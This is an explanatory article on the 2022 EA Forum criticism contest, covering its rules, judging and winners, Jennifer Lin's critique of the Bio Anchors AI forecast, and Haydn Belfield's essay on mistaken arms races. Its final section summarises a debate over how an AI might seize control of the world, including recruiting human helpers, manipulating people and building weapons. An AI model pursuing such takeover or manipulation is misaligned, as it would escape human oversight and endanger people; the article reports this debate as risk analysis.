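# The 2022 EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest and its entries on AI risk

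## How the contest worked and what won

The EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest was a 2022 writing competition on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main online discussion board of the effective altruism movement. Its three organisers invited anyone, inside or outside the movement, to criticise its ideas, research and institutions, and they awarded $120,000 for the best entries. Red teaming means looking for the strongest reasonable case against a plan or claim, regardless of one's own view of it.

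Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good per unit of money or time. Much of its early work compared charities that fight poverty and disease. By 2022 many members had also adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. If the future could hold far more people than are alive now, then existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future value, matters enormously even when its probability is small. That argument was largely why AI became a main priority. Many members expected AI to match or surpass human abilities within decades, and they feared that such systems might pursue goals nobody intended or give dangerous power to whoever controlled them. Much of the movement's planning was therefore influenced by AI timelines, which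 are estimates of when AI of a given, very high level of capability will arrive. One of the contest's judges, who posts as technicalities, complained in *What I learned from the criticism contest* (2022) that almost all the academic papers submitted dealt with EA as it was before this "longtermist shift".

### Organisers, money and rules

On March 25, 2022, Lizka Vaintrob, Fin Moorhouse and Joshua Teperowski Monrad proposed the contest in *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming*, arguing that good criticism is undersupplied relative to its value. Vaintrob was the content specialist at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports the movement and runs the Forum. Moorhouse was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Monrad worked on biosecurity at Effective Giving.

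The organisers gave fuller reasons for the contest at its launch on June 1. Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) pointed out that a company that fails to make a profit eventually closes, while a charity can keep raising money whether or not it achieves anything, so someone has to deliberately tell charities when they are failing. Checking other people's facts is also thankless work. The organisers worried too that people in EA would become more deferential as the movement grew, and they quoted a talk by Will MacAskill, one of EA's founders, who feared a club in which people had to hold certain beliefs to get funding.

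The FTX Future Fund's Regranting Program funded the contest. The fund was the grant-making arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, which collapsed weeks after the results. CEA provided operational support, such as coordinating between the judges. The Forum was not a sponsor and accepted no liability for the prizes.

Entrants could post on the Forum under the contest's tag or send their work through a form, anonymously if they wished, until September 1. Work was eligible if it dated from March 25 or later, though the organisers had promised in the pre-announcement to accept anything from March 21 onwards. They said the judges would ask something like "to what extent did this cause me to change my mind about something ..." Becoming much more or less confident counted as changing one's mind.

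They also listed seven virtues, though a winner did not need to have them all. An entry should be critical, and it should be important to the movement's ability to do good. It should be constructive and action-relevant, recommending a specific and realistic change where possible. It should be transparent and legible, so that readers can see how confident the author is and where to push back. It should also be aware, addressing existing replies to its argument; novel, offering new arguments or a new way of presenting old ones; and focused on a few claims or texts.

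In the spring, readers of the pre-announcement objected that a prize for critical writing would push authors towards harsher conclusions than they would otherwise reach. The launch rules addressed this by allowing an author to win even after checking a text's arguments and sources and finding them sound. The organisers did not want personal attacks, and they cautioned against questioning a specific person's motives, especially without asking that person first.

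The contest was open to both within-framework criticism, which accepts EA's basic aims and methods but disputes how people apply them, and foundational criticism, which disputes the aims, methods or assumptions themselves.

The regular prizes were $20,000 for winners, $5,000 for runners-up and $1,000 for honourable mentions. The first person to refer a winning piece that its author had not entered would get 5% of the award, or $1,000 on a $20,000 prize. The organisers had set aside $100,000 in total and were willing to exceed it. They also offered a single $100,000 prize for work likely to cause "a very significant course adjustment in effective altruism", but no such prize appears among the awards.

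### The judging

The panel had thirteen members at launch, including the three organisers. The others included Zachary Robinson, chief of staff at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the AI doctoral student Tan Zhi Xuan, and a blogger who writes as Applied Divinity Studies. Four of the thirteen worked for CEA or sat on its board. One of these, Nicole Ross, later stepped down because of other commitments. The organisers also brought in Aaron Gertler and Bruce Tsai to help with the volume of entries.

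Judges had to recuse themselves if a conflict of interest would stop them from assessing an entry fairly, and entrants could ask for a particular judge to stand aside. The rule mattered because one winning entry was a long critique of CEA. It could not work for Zvi Mowshowitz's entry, which criticised the contest itself and so gave every judge a conflict.

No judge could veto a winner. The organisers feared that vetoes would favour pieces that satisfied everyone, and they were willing to reward a disputed entry if it had strong advocates. The judges left several disagreements unresolved, so a prize does not mean that all or even most of them agreed with the piece.

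The contest drew 341 submissions, 105 through the form. The organisers disqualified about 45, usually because the work predated the March cutoff, and about 60 became finalists. The judges cast nearly 800 votes. Every submission got at least two, which took up 682 votes and left little more than a hundred for comparing the strongest entries more closely. The ten entries that won top or second prizes each got at least four votes, but some of the honourable mentions got only two. Gavin Leech and Bruce Tsai together gave more than a quarter of the scores, and the judge who wrote *What I learned from the criticism contest* had read 170 entries, about half.

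### The winners

*Criticism and Red Teaming Contest* (2022), an EA Forum index of the entries, dates the results to October 1. Alex Bates, who posts as Froolow, won the largest award for two essays on the charity evaluator GiveWell. Because the essays overlapped, the judges set the award at the sum of one top prize and one second prize. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of a leading AI forecast, and Lukas Gloor won the same amount for *Population Ethics without Axiology* (2022). One of the twenty honourable mentions went to McGuire, Dupret and Plant (2022) for reworking GiveWell's figures on treating children for intestinal worms.

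| Prize | Winner | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | Alex Bates (two essays) | GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model; uncertainty analysis |
| $20,000 | Jennifer Lin | A forecast of when powerful AI will arrive |
| $20,000 | Lukas Gloor | Population ethics |
| $5,000 | Haydn Belfield | Mistaken beliefs about being in an arms race |
| $5,000 | Toby Crisford | Anthropic shadow |
| $5,000 | "eaanonymous1234" | Animal Charity Evaluators |
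| $5,000 | "AnonymousEAForumAccount" | CEA's community building |
| $5,000 | Nuño Sempere | Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants |
| $5,000 | Tyler Alterman | EA as an all-consuming way of life |
| $5,000 | Michael Nielsen | EA as a whole |
| $1,000 each (7) | Nicolas Côté and Bastian Steuwer; Michael Plant; Richard Pettigrew; David Thorstad; Eli Lifland; Magnus Vinding; Spencer Greenberg | Philosophy, including the case for reducing existential risk |
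| $1,000 each (2) | "cwa"; Corentin Biteau | Climate and energy |
| $1,000 each (4) | Sam Nolan; Michael Plant; McGuire and colleagues; Nuño Sempere (a private submission) | Work by particular organisations |
| $1,000 each (7) | Abraham Rowe; Elizabeth Van Nostrand; Jan Kulveit; "AnonymousThrowAway"; Zvi Mowshowitz; "Helen"; Étienne Fortier-Dubois | The movement's culture and practices |

The top prizes totalled $65,000, the second prizes $35,000 and the honourable mentions $20,000. The panel gave a further $1,000, from the Forum team's budget, to a reader's comment on Thorstad's entry.

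Bates builds cost-effectiveness models for a large pharmaceutical company. GiveWell compares charities in a spreadsheet that expresses the value of each as a multiple of the value of giving cash directly to poor households, and Bates rebuilt most of that spreadsheet to see where it might go wrong. For all but one of the charities, the new version came within 35% of GiveWell's result. Bates also entered the critique in GiveWell's own competition, calling GiveWell's model "of very high quality" in *Alex Bates Change Our Mind Contest entry*. The main complaint was that GiveWell produced a best guess for each charity but made no systematic attempt to work out how far off it might be. Health economists routinely estimate this uncertainty by giving each input a range of plausible values, recalculating the result many times with values drawn from those ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation), and looking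 at how widely the results vary.

Only the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, came out very differently. Bates blamed a "fairly serious error" by GiveWell, which assumed that preventing one malaria death with drugs also prevents half an indirect death but had forgotten to assume the same for nets. GiveWell rejected this the following year, replying that its estimate for nets started from deaths from all causes, which already include indirect deaths, while its estimate for drugs started from malaria cases, so indirect deaths had to be added. Bates accepted this correction but not GiveWell's defence of how it spread extra income across a household, a method that still differed between cash transfers and deworming.

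GiveWell conceded more on uncertainty. In December 2023 it published *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, which said it planned to routinely show a 25th and a 75th percentile beside each key input and to run simple simulations for some programmes. The worked example, a bed-net campaign in Uganda, has a best guess of 18 times the value of cash and a range from 7 to 27. GiveWell thanks Bates and Nolan in the document, but as entrants in its own competition, and much of the document responds to a different critic, Noah Haber. GiveWell still planned to rank programmes by best guess and expected no large shift in its grants.

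The $1,000 entry on deworming arguably did as much by the organisers' test. GiveWell had assumed in its model that treated children would have higher incomes for 40 years, with no decline in the gain. McGuire and colleagues noticed that data from the main study behind the model pointed to a decline, and GiveWell agreed that including it would lower the estimate. GiveWell said that an earlier correction would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million in grants. McGuire and colleagues first estimated that the decline would reduce cost-effectiveness by 60–70%, then lowered that figure to 10–30% in February 2023 after GiveWell argued for a higher starting value.

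Population ethics deals with choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be. Philosophers often begin with an axiology, a theory of what is valuable in itself. If happiness is valuable in itself, for example, then adding happy people makes the world better, other things being equal. In *Population Ethics without Axiology*, Gloor drops that starting point and argues that things are good only in relation to somebody's interests or goals. The idea owes much to the philosopher Johann Frick, who compares having children with making promises. He argues that we have good reason to keep a promise we have made, but no reason to make promises just so that more promises are kept.

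"Focus on people's interests and goals" is fairly clear advice when the population is fixed, but not when a choice brings new people into existence, because neither the number of interests nor their content is settled in advance. Gloor's solution has two levels. A minimal morality, "don't be a jerk", applies to everyone. People who want to go further and do the most moral thing possible have to decide for themselves what that means, just as "athletic fitness" means one thing for a sprinter and another for a marathon runner. Gloor considers it defensible to put existing people first, to give equal weight to possible people who would be glad to have lived, or to concentrate on sparing possible people a bad life.

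On this view, concern for a vast future population is one reasonable ambition among several, although Gloor thinks that all but the strongest forms of longtermism survive under plausible assumptions. The piece does little to persuade readers who believe that some things are good regardless of what anyone wants, since Gloor argues against moral realism in a separate series of essays. The judges admired the piece's ambition but found it very abstract.

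Crisford's runner-up entry also challenged a theoretical concept, anthropic shadow. This is the idea that the historical record makes extinction-level disasters look rarer than they are, because nobody survives the worst ones to record them. Crisford used toy examples to argue that estimates of how often such disasters happen don't need to be corrected for this. The judges would have been glad to discard the concept, but they doubted that it had ever influenced many decisions.

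Three second prizes went to critiques of organisations. The anonymous evaluation of Animal Charity Evaluators argued that the group explained its recommendations poorly, underrated reforms to animal welfare and tried to fill too many roles. The critique of CEA listed understaffing, too few project evaluations and poor public communication, though many of its examples came from an earlier, more turbulent period. Sempere modelled the effects of $200 million that Open Philanthropy spent on criminal justice reform in the United States and estimated that the money did less good than the funder's grants in global health and development. The panel liked the choice of such a powerful target but was disappointed that the model left out second-order effects, which might be unusually large in this field.

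Alterman wrote from the experience of coming to treat every part of life as a means to doing good and later giving that up. Even a strict utilitarian has reasons to see friends or read novels, since rested and happy people work better. But Alterman argued that doing these things because they are useful makes them less useful, much as a favourite book changes when one reads it only for a grade. Nielsen's essay, the last of the seven, was about EA as a whole.

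Only two of the ten main prizewinners wrote directly about AI. Lin wrote about the forecast, and Belfield about the danger that well-meaning people will convince themselves they are in a race. Together they received $25,000 of the $120,000, or about 21%.

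## Jennifer Lin's challenge to a leading AI forecast

Jennifer Lin won a prize for *A review of the Bio-Anchors report* (2022). Bio Anchors is a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when transformative AI (AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution's) would arrive. Lin had worked in theoretical physics before moving to the Future of Humanity Institute.

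The Biological Anchors report (Bio Anchors) was among the most influential documents on AI timelines. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) cites a survey of what people deferred to on the subject, in which Bio Anchors came second to the respondents' own reasoning.

### How the forecast works

According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, Cotra forecast when transformative AI will arrive by asking how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford that much. Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

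Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, looked for comparisons in biology. Three of her six estimates start from the human brain, which she took to perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, and that it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The cost of training is then

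training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the computation per second of experience and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples the model needs, which grows a little more slowly than the model does (α is about 0.8). H is the horizon, roughly how much experience the model has to go through before anyone can tell whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once. A model that has to learn a new profession might not find out for months, and each example then costs far more.

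Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, so she split the brain-based estimate into three.

| Anchor | Basis of comparison | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to about 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like model, seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
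| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-like model, hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-like model, months to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

She then used trends in spending and prices to project how much computation a developer could buy each year, and estimated how much more that computation could do with better algorithms. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the chance that a developer could buy enough computation by then. If none of the anchors was enough, Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century. The blogger Scott Alexander reported her results in *Biological Anchors*, an earlier review of the report: a 10% chance by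 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Cotra spent less time on the evolution anchor than on any other. Nervous systems have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. Most of our ancestors over that period were tiny, so she assumed that the average one had the brain of a nematode worm, at 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any moment. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

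People read this figure as an upper bound because natural selection has no foresight. If evolution produced the human brain with 10⁴¹ FLOP, engineers deliberately trying to build intelligence should not need more. Cotra pointed out that engineers could use smaller populations and test for ability more cleanly than survival in the wild does. She also noted that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, used less computation in all its training than evolution used in one second. If its training had been only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as a primitive jellyfish.

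Cotra therefore estimated about a 90% chance that the amount of computation evolution used, or less, would be enough for transformative AI. She thought 75% was defensible but did not see how anyone could defend 50% or lower. The bound mattered most to sceptics, because someone who doubted all the anchors that required less computation could still conclude that transformative AI was likely this century, provided that computation kept getting cheaper.

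### Whether the methods of 2020 would scale

Cotra openly stated that her forecast depends on the assumption that researchers could probably reach transformative AI using 2020 methods with vastly more computation and data. Lin argued that nobody had given a good reason to believe this assumption.

One reason Bio Anchors gave was the universal approximation theorem, which applies to feedforward networks. These networks pass their input through layers of simple units, without loops. A large enough one can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. If intelligent behaviour amounts to such a function, some network can approximate it.

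But the theorem only establishes that the right network exists, and training may never find it. Lin used addition as an example. A feedforward network can easily contain the circuitry for adding long numbers, but if it is trained only on numbers of up to *n* digits, it will not learn to add numbers of *n* + 1 digits. Many functions fit the training examples, and nothing in the examples favours the general procedure that children learn at school.

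For a broader account, Lin turned to a theory of deep learning by the physicists Dan Roberts and Sho Yaida. They derived an approximate formula for what a feedforward network has learned by the end of its training, and it has the form of a regression:

f(x) ≈ w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

Here x is the input, each φ is a feature of it (some property the network computes), and each w is a weight. The network multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Lin considered it a big improvement that the network computes the features itself, since people had to design them by hand in older kinds of machine learning. But the computation is still narrow. For instance, it can't store an intermediate result and return to it later.

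A reader on the EA Forum, who said they knew nothing about machine learning, pointed out that Lin's argument dealt only with feedforward networks. It didn't cover recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next and do far better at generating text, or transformers, the design behind GPT-3. The reader also wondered how limiting a weighted sum could be if the network could learn almost any feature.

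Lin agreed about the other architectures. She had no crisp argument that they would fail to scale and had not meant to claim one. She wanted to show that the theorem was not evidence for scaling, and to give an example of how theory might one day settle such questions for other designs. Days after the results, she conceded that the hypothesis she could rule out, that plain feedforward networks would scale to general intelligence, was close to a straw man.

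So the argument removes one support for Cotra's condition but not the others. The more important support was the empirical evidence that simple training methods had already produced many useful behaviours, including fluent language. Cotra saw no strong reason to think that these methods would stop working at a larger scale.

### Whether evolution sets a bound

Lin's argument about evolution is better, and it does not depend on any particular architecture. Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP is an estimate of the computation performed by all the nervous systems that evolution tried. It doesn't indicate which designs to try, so a programmer with that much computation would still have to specify a set of candidates. If the set leaves out every design that works, no amount of computation will help, and a set broad enough to reliably include one may be far too large to search.

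Evolution had a workable set of algorithms, defined by the ways genes can build nervous systems. Lin thought this set was much larger than the range of algorithms in use in 2020, "in a way that we don't even know how to specify", as Ahuja and Schmidt quote her. In brains, signals run backwards as well as forwards. The rule for how a brain's state changes from moment to moment also seems more complicated than in artificial networks. A brain's architecture can change during an animal's life, whereas designers usually fix a network's architecture before training.

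Lin proposed another way to get a bound: define a space of designs that includes animal brains, then work out how much computation various algorithms would need to search it. Trying every design in turn would give the worst case, but that bound would be of little help. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, or six billion bits, so the number of possible genomes of that length has about 1.8 billion digits. Evolution tried only a minute fraction of them, and 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough for a comparable search only if someone could reproduce how evolution avoided the rest.

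A rerun would also need an environment that rewards intelligence, and simulated bodies to connect the candidate brains to it. Lin did not expect this to hold up progress, given the state of virtual reality, but thought it could make up a large share of the computation. Nuño Sempere, another of the contest's prizewinners, considered worlds as simple as the video game Minecraft or a global weather model. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running either for a billion years would add at most about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is negligible compared with 10⁴¹. Another blogger estimated 10⁶⁰ FLOP for a world that simulates living things atom by atom. The estimates differ by thirty orders of magnitude because nobody knows how detailed the world has to be. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours trying to describe the simplest world that could produce intelligent life and made little progress. They did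 not feel qualified to put a number on Lin's argument about the search space.

Cotra's 90% estimate was conditional on researchers having access to the data and environments they needed, but not on their having a suitable search space.

The Forum reader replied that nobody would rerun evolution so literally. Engineers could skip most of it, force useful mutations and set challenges that demand intelligence, all with a fraction of the computation. The reader added that insisting on a specification of the final model before taking the forecast seriously is like waiting to see an epidemic before preparing for one. Both points are reasonable, but they only make it plausible that some route requiring less computation exists. They don't establish a bound, and a sceptic who doubts that the necessary designs are within reach has no reason to accept them. Lin promised an answer, and the reader told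 her not to feel obliged.

### A disagreement about priors

The panel praised the review for clearly explaining a long report as well as critiquing it, but complained that it gave little help to people who have to make decisions now. One judge later wrote that they had become less convinced that the evolution anchor was a good reason to expect transformative AI by 2100, the kind of change of mind the contest was meant to reward.

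A commenter on *A review of the Bio-Anchors report* reduced Lin's disagreement with Cotra to whether the brain has some "special sauce", an ingredient missing from current algorithms that a search modelled on evolution would also fail to find. The commenter put Lin's probability for this at about 50% and Cotra's at about 10%, and thought even 5% generous given the progress of AI. Lin accepted this description. She replied that as long as this number was a free parameter, "the uncertainty in this parameter may dominate the timelines conversation", and she wanted more people to work on estimating it.

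The forecast is indeed very sensitive to it. Cotra assumed that a missing ingredient would rule out transformative AI this century, so raising its probability from 10% to 50% cuts her chance of transformative AI by any given date this century by four ninths. The chance by 2052 falls from 50% to about 28%, and the chance by 2100 from almost 80% to about 44%. The median date moves past 2100. With the commenter's 5%, the chance by 2052 rises only to about 53%. Lin had taken exactly the position that Cotra did not see how anyone could defend, and Cotra's detailed work on the other anchors could do little to persuade someone who held it.

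Lin could also imagine that transformative AI would need a paradigm more efficient than deep learning, and that the breakthroughs might take well over thirty years. Cotra, by contrast, had moved her own median estimate earlier by 2022, to 2040.

### What happened to the forecast

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that Cotra's premises held up remarkably well but that her date was about twenty years too late. The figures come from a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to check Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation, the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were fairly close on spending and the price of computation. Their main error was on algorithmic progress, which they estimated at about 1.3-fold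 a year when it was about threefold.

Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research" on this input. Her main evidence was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, partly because researchers could not measure it directly. But matching the 2012 system had become easy. Later research found much faster gains on hard tasks at the frontier, where there was more room for improvement.

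A simplified calculation shows how much this mattered. Alexander describes the distance to cover as twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and the medium-horizon anchor. If effective computation grows by a constant factor *g* each year, covering that distance takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(*g*) years.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years from 2020 | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected growth | 3.6× | 21.6 | 2041–42 |
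| Expected growth, but with algorithms improving at the observed 3× | 8.3× | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Observed growth | 10.7× | 11.7 | 2031–32 |

This calculation treats the target as known and the growth as constant, whereas Cotra's model had a wide range of targets, so it is not a new forecast. But it does show that algorithmic progress accounts for about 8.5 of the 9.9 years' difference. Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's full model and got a date of 2030.

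Some critics had anticipated the problem. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn argued that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected and that she should have treated such inputs as uncertain instead of giving each a single value. Hobbhahn would also have cut the weight on the evolution anchor to 3%. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had spent too little time on the inputs that mattered. These criticisms were more useful than Lin's to anyone making plans in 2022, because Lin's doubts suggested later dates and Cotra's dates were already too late.

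Progress since then also counts heavily against a 50% chance of a missing ingredient. In February 2026, Alexander reported that AI systems could do most tasks that take a person seconds, were working through those that take hours, and were close to doing those that take a full day. By late 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The improvement came from more computation and steadily better algorithms, much as Cotra had supposed, and Alexander sees no change of paradigm along the way.

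None of this repairs the argument from evolution. If transformative AI arrives at 10³⁵ FLOP, nobody will find out whether 10⁴¹ would have been enough to rerun evolution, and Lin's objection will be correct but unimportant. Cotra's condition as she stated it also remains untested, because developers kept improving the algorithms of 2020, faster than she had expected, instead of only adding computation. But the record does show that a flaw in an argument for an upper bound is a poor reason to expect a late date. Lin had shown that the true requirement could be higher than Cotra thought, but it could also be lower, or developers could reach it sooner.

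One reply to Alexander's verdict, on the forum LessWrong, argued that a forecast should be judged by its accuracy, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who had dismissed the whole method in 2021, did better by expecting AI sooner. Alexander had excused the strangest anchors because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, leaving the plausible ones in the middle. The critic thought that a calculation made up mostly of worms was a sign that the reasoning behind the other anchors was unrealistic too. Combining several guesses works if each is wrong by a factor of two, the critic argued, but not if one is wrong by a factor of infinity. Lin's missing ingredient would be an error of the second kind, although the critic was defending Yudkowsky, who expected AI sooner.

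The same critic argued that there had been a paradigm shift. From about 2024, developers made models much more capable by letting them reason at length before answering. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the last. Alexander considers the change too small to upset a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter on the reply agreed, arguing that long reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring people. The change is relevant to Lin's point about memory. A model that writes out its working can read it back, so it can store intermediate results in a way that a single pass through a feedforward network cannot. This let developers get around that limit while still using transformers.

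Lin has since studied what trained networks compute, a question close to the one she wanted others to take up. In 2024 she and her colleagues reported that a network trained on the board game Othello had learned "a bag of heuristics", or many separate rules of thumb, and in 2025 she asked whether systems based on language models can plan with a model of the world. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) is closer still to the review. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical tool also used in the regression theory she relied on in 2022, to look for the features a network has learned. In July 2026 she helped launch PIRAMID, a research programme that applies ideas from physics to the same problem.

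## Entries that questioned the AI race and the priority given to AI risk

Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) dealt with what people might do out of fear that somebody else would get powerful AI first. Belfield, then at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, warned that well-meaning experts could speed up the technology they feared. The warning rests on two episodes in American history, drawn mostly from Richard Rhodes's book on the atomic bomb and the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner who became a whistleblower.

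### Two mistaken races

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to press for an American atomic programme. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy nucleus, and Szilárd feared that Hitler would get a bomb. Roosevelt approved serious work in October 1941, and in its peak year the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP.

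Germany decided against a bomb programme in June 1942. Its physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms factories needed the workers and raw materials. Werner Heisenberg, the chief scientist, also couldn't guarantee that fission would not ignite the atmosphere. The Americans carried on for three more years. Joseph Rotblat learned in the autumn of 1944 that there was no German programme to deter, and was the only scientist to resign over it. Officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why he was leaving.

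The second episode began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik. In November the Gaither Report warned the American government of a "missile gap". By the summer of 1958 the US Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet missiles, perhaps as early as 1959, and thousands in the following decade. A force of that size could have destroyed most American bombers before they took off, leaving the country unable to retaliate. Ellsberg worked on this problem at RAND, a research institute that advised the military. In 1961 he learned of a new intelligence estimate that the Soviets had four missiles, all at one site. The United States had about forty. Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages".

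Belfield guesses that the first sprint brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade and the second brought the missile build-up forward by about five years. The timing may have mattered a great deal, because proposals for international control might have had a better chance if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. A mistaken sprint can also start a real race. The Soviets tested a bomb in 1949, only four years after the Americans, largely because their spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project.

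### The "AGI gap"

Ellsberg's description of RAND in the late 1950s gave Belfield "a strange, gnawing sense of familiarity". The analysts believed they were "in the most literal sense working to save the world". They kept the lights on all night, talked only about work at lunch and argued bluntly. When Ellsberg, the most junior person in the room, first gave an opinion, a senior colleague told him he was absolutely wrong, and Ellsberg felt he had found a home. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks and said he would have done the job without pay. He and another young colleague didn't join the generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. Belfield had heard people concerned about AI make the same remarks about pensions and working for free.

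Belfield feared that such people would one day believe in an "AGI gap". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. If they thought a dangerous rival had more than a 10% chance of building it first, they might campaign for a sprint on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which at 0.4% of GDP would cost about $84 billion a year. Belfield thought the most likely version was an American project driven by fear of a Chinese one. If China was not sprinting, the main effect would be to bring AGI sooner, with its safety problems still unsolved.

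Belfield advised checking that the race is real, being careful about secrecy, and not giving up one's power as an expert too easily. To check for a race, investigators could look for researchers who suddenly stop publishing, follow government spending, and track the location of large stocks of computing hardware. The warning about secrecy comes from both cases. American officials classified the 1961 estimate above Top Secret, which helped sustain the public's belief in the missile gap after insiders knew it was false.

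One reader found the advice about power puzzling and pointed out that the atomic scientists had used theirs very effectively, but for the wrong goal. Belfield answered that scientists have power at two stages, since they can decline to campaign for a sprint and can leave one that turns out to be unnecessary, as Rotblat did. The panel liked the historical analogy but found the suggestions vague and wondered how many of them readers already accepted.

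A more serious objection was that a handful of examples picked by one author can't show whether overestimating a rival is more common than underestimating one. The essay mentions that American intelligence underestimated the Soviets by expecting them to need a decade to build a bomb, but doesn't include this in its lessons. Belfield adds two more false alarms. In the 1950s the United States built more than 2,500 bombers to match a Soviet fleet that turned out to be tiny, and in the 1970s the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme partly because it wrongly assumed that the Americans were cheating on a treaty. Belfield agreed with the objection and said the essay was a cautionary tale, meant to make people ask "wait am I in an Ellsberg situation?"

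That is a fair defence, but it leaves open what to do when the answer is unclear. Another commenter asked what would have happened if Hitler had been building a bomb. In that case, holding back could have been disastrous, so the atomic scientists may have been right to start, given what they knew in 1939. Belfield had already made this point in the essay. The better lesson comes from later, when the evidence changed and neither programme slowed down. It suggests agreeing in advance on what evidence would end a sprint and who is allowed to see it, which is more specific than any of Belfield's three recommendations.

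### Whether there is a race now

Belfield returned to the subject in July 2022, warning policymakers in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about claims of new arms races. In a September post on the Forum, Belfield considered a rival who really was close to deploying advanced AI, and favoured an agreement before deployment as the least bad response.

The campaign Belfield had predicted came two years later. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI. Critics on the Forum accused China hawks of manufacturing an arms race, and the argument that followed included links to Belfield's essay. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan with "Winning the Race" in its title.

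The evidence from China that year was mixed. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, had openly described AGI as its goal. But the Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan, issued in August 2025, mainly aimed to spread AI through industry and public services, and its targets were for adoption rather than for reaching AGI first. So companies in the two countries were competing, but the published plans did not show a state-led sprint to AGI like the one American officials invoked. A secret programme would not appear in published plans, which is why Belfield wanted better ways of detecting one.

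Belfield was wrong about who would pay. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent well over $300 billion on capital projects, much of it on AI data centres. That is more than three times the cost of the imagined government sprint. These companies were plainly racing each other, so their spending did not depend on a mistaken belief about their rivals. The essay is most useful for judging claims about foreign governments, and less useful to a company whose competitors announce their progress every few months.

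### Whether AI could take over

Other entrants asked whether AI risk deserved so much attention. James Fodor examined three recent articles, by Cotra, Yudkowsky and Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky, on how an AI might seize control of the world. He argued that all three skipped over the practical difficulties. His entry won no prize, although one judge named it among their favourites.

More thinking doesn't automatically produce more science. The number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but progress hasn't obviously accelerated. Fodor suspected that data, equipment and institutions are often the bottleneck. Weapons are harder still, because somebody has to build and test them. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production. An AI trying to kill everyone with an artificial bacterium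 would need years of laboratory work to find out whether it worked.

Fodor also doubted that an AI could recruit enough human helpers. Napoleon and Hitler won followers through personal presence and past success, which are hard to convey in text. A human front man could turn on the AI, and governments could freeze its money. Fodor also found it unclear how an AI would learn to manipulate people.

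A commenter replied that an AI would learn from reading the whole internet and talking to millions of people. That prediction has held up well, since chatbots now have hundreds of millions of users. The commenter also argued that greater intelligence reduces the need for experiments, much as an expert can finish a video game far faster than a good player, and that an AI needs only one of many possible technologies to work. The commenter expected the step from human-level AI to swarms of tiny robots to take between a day and five years.

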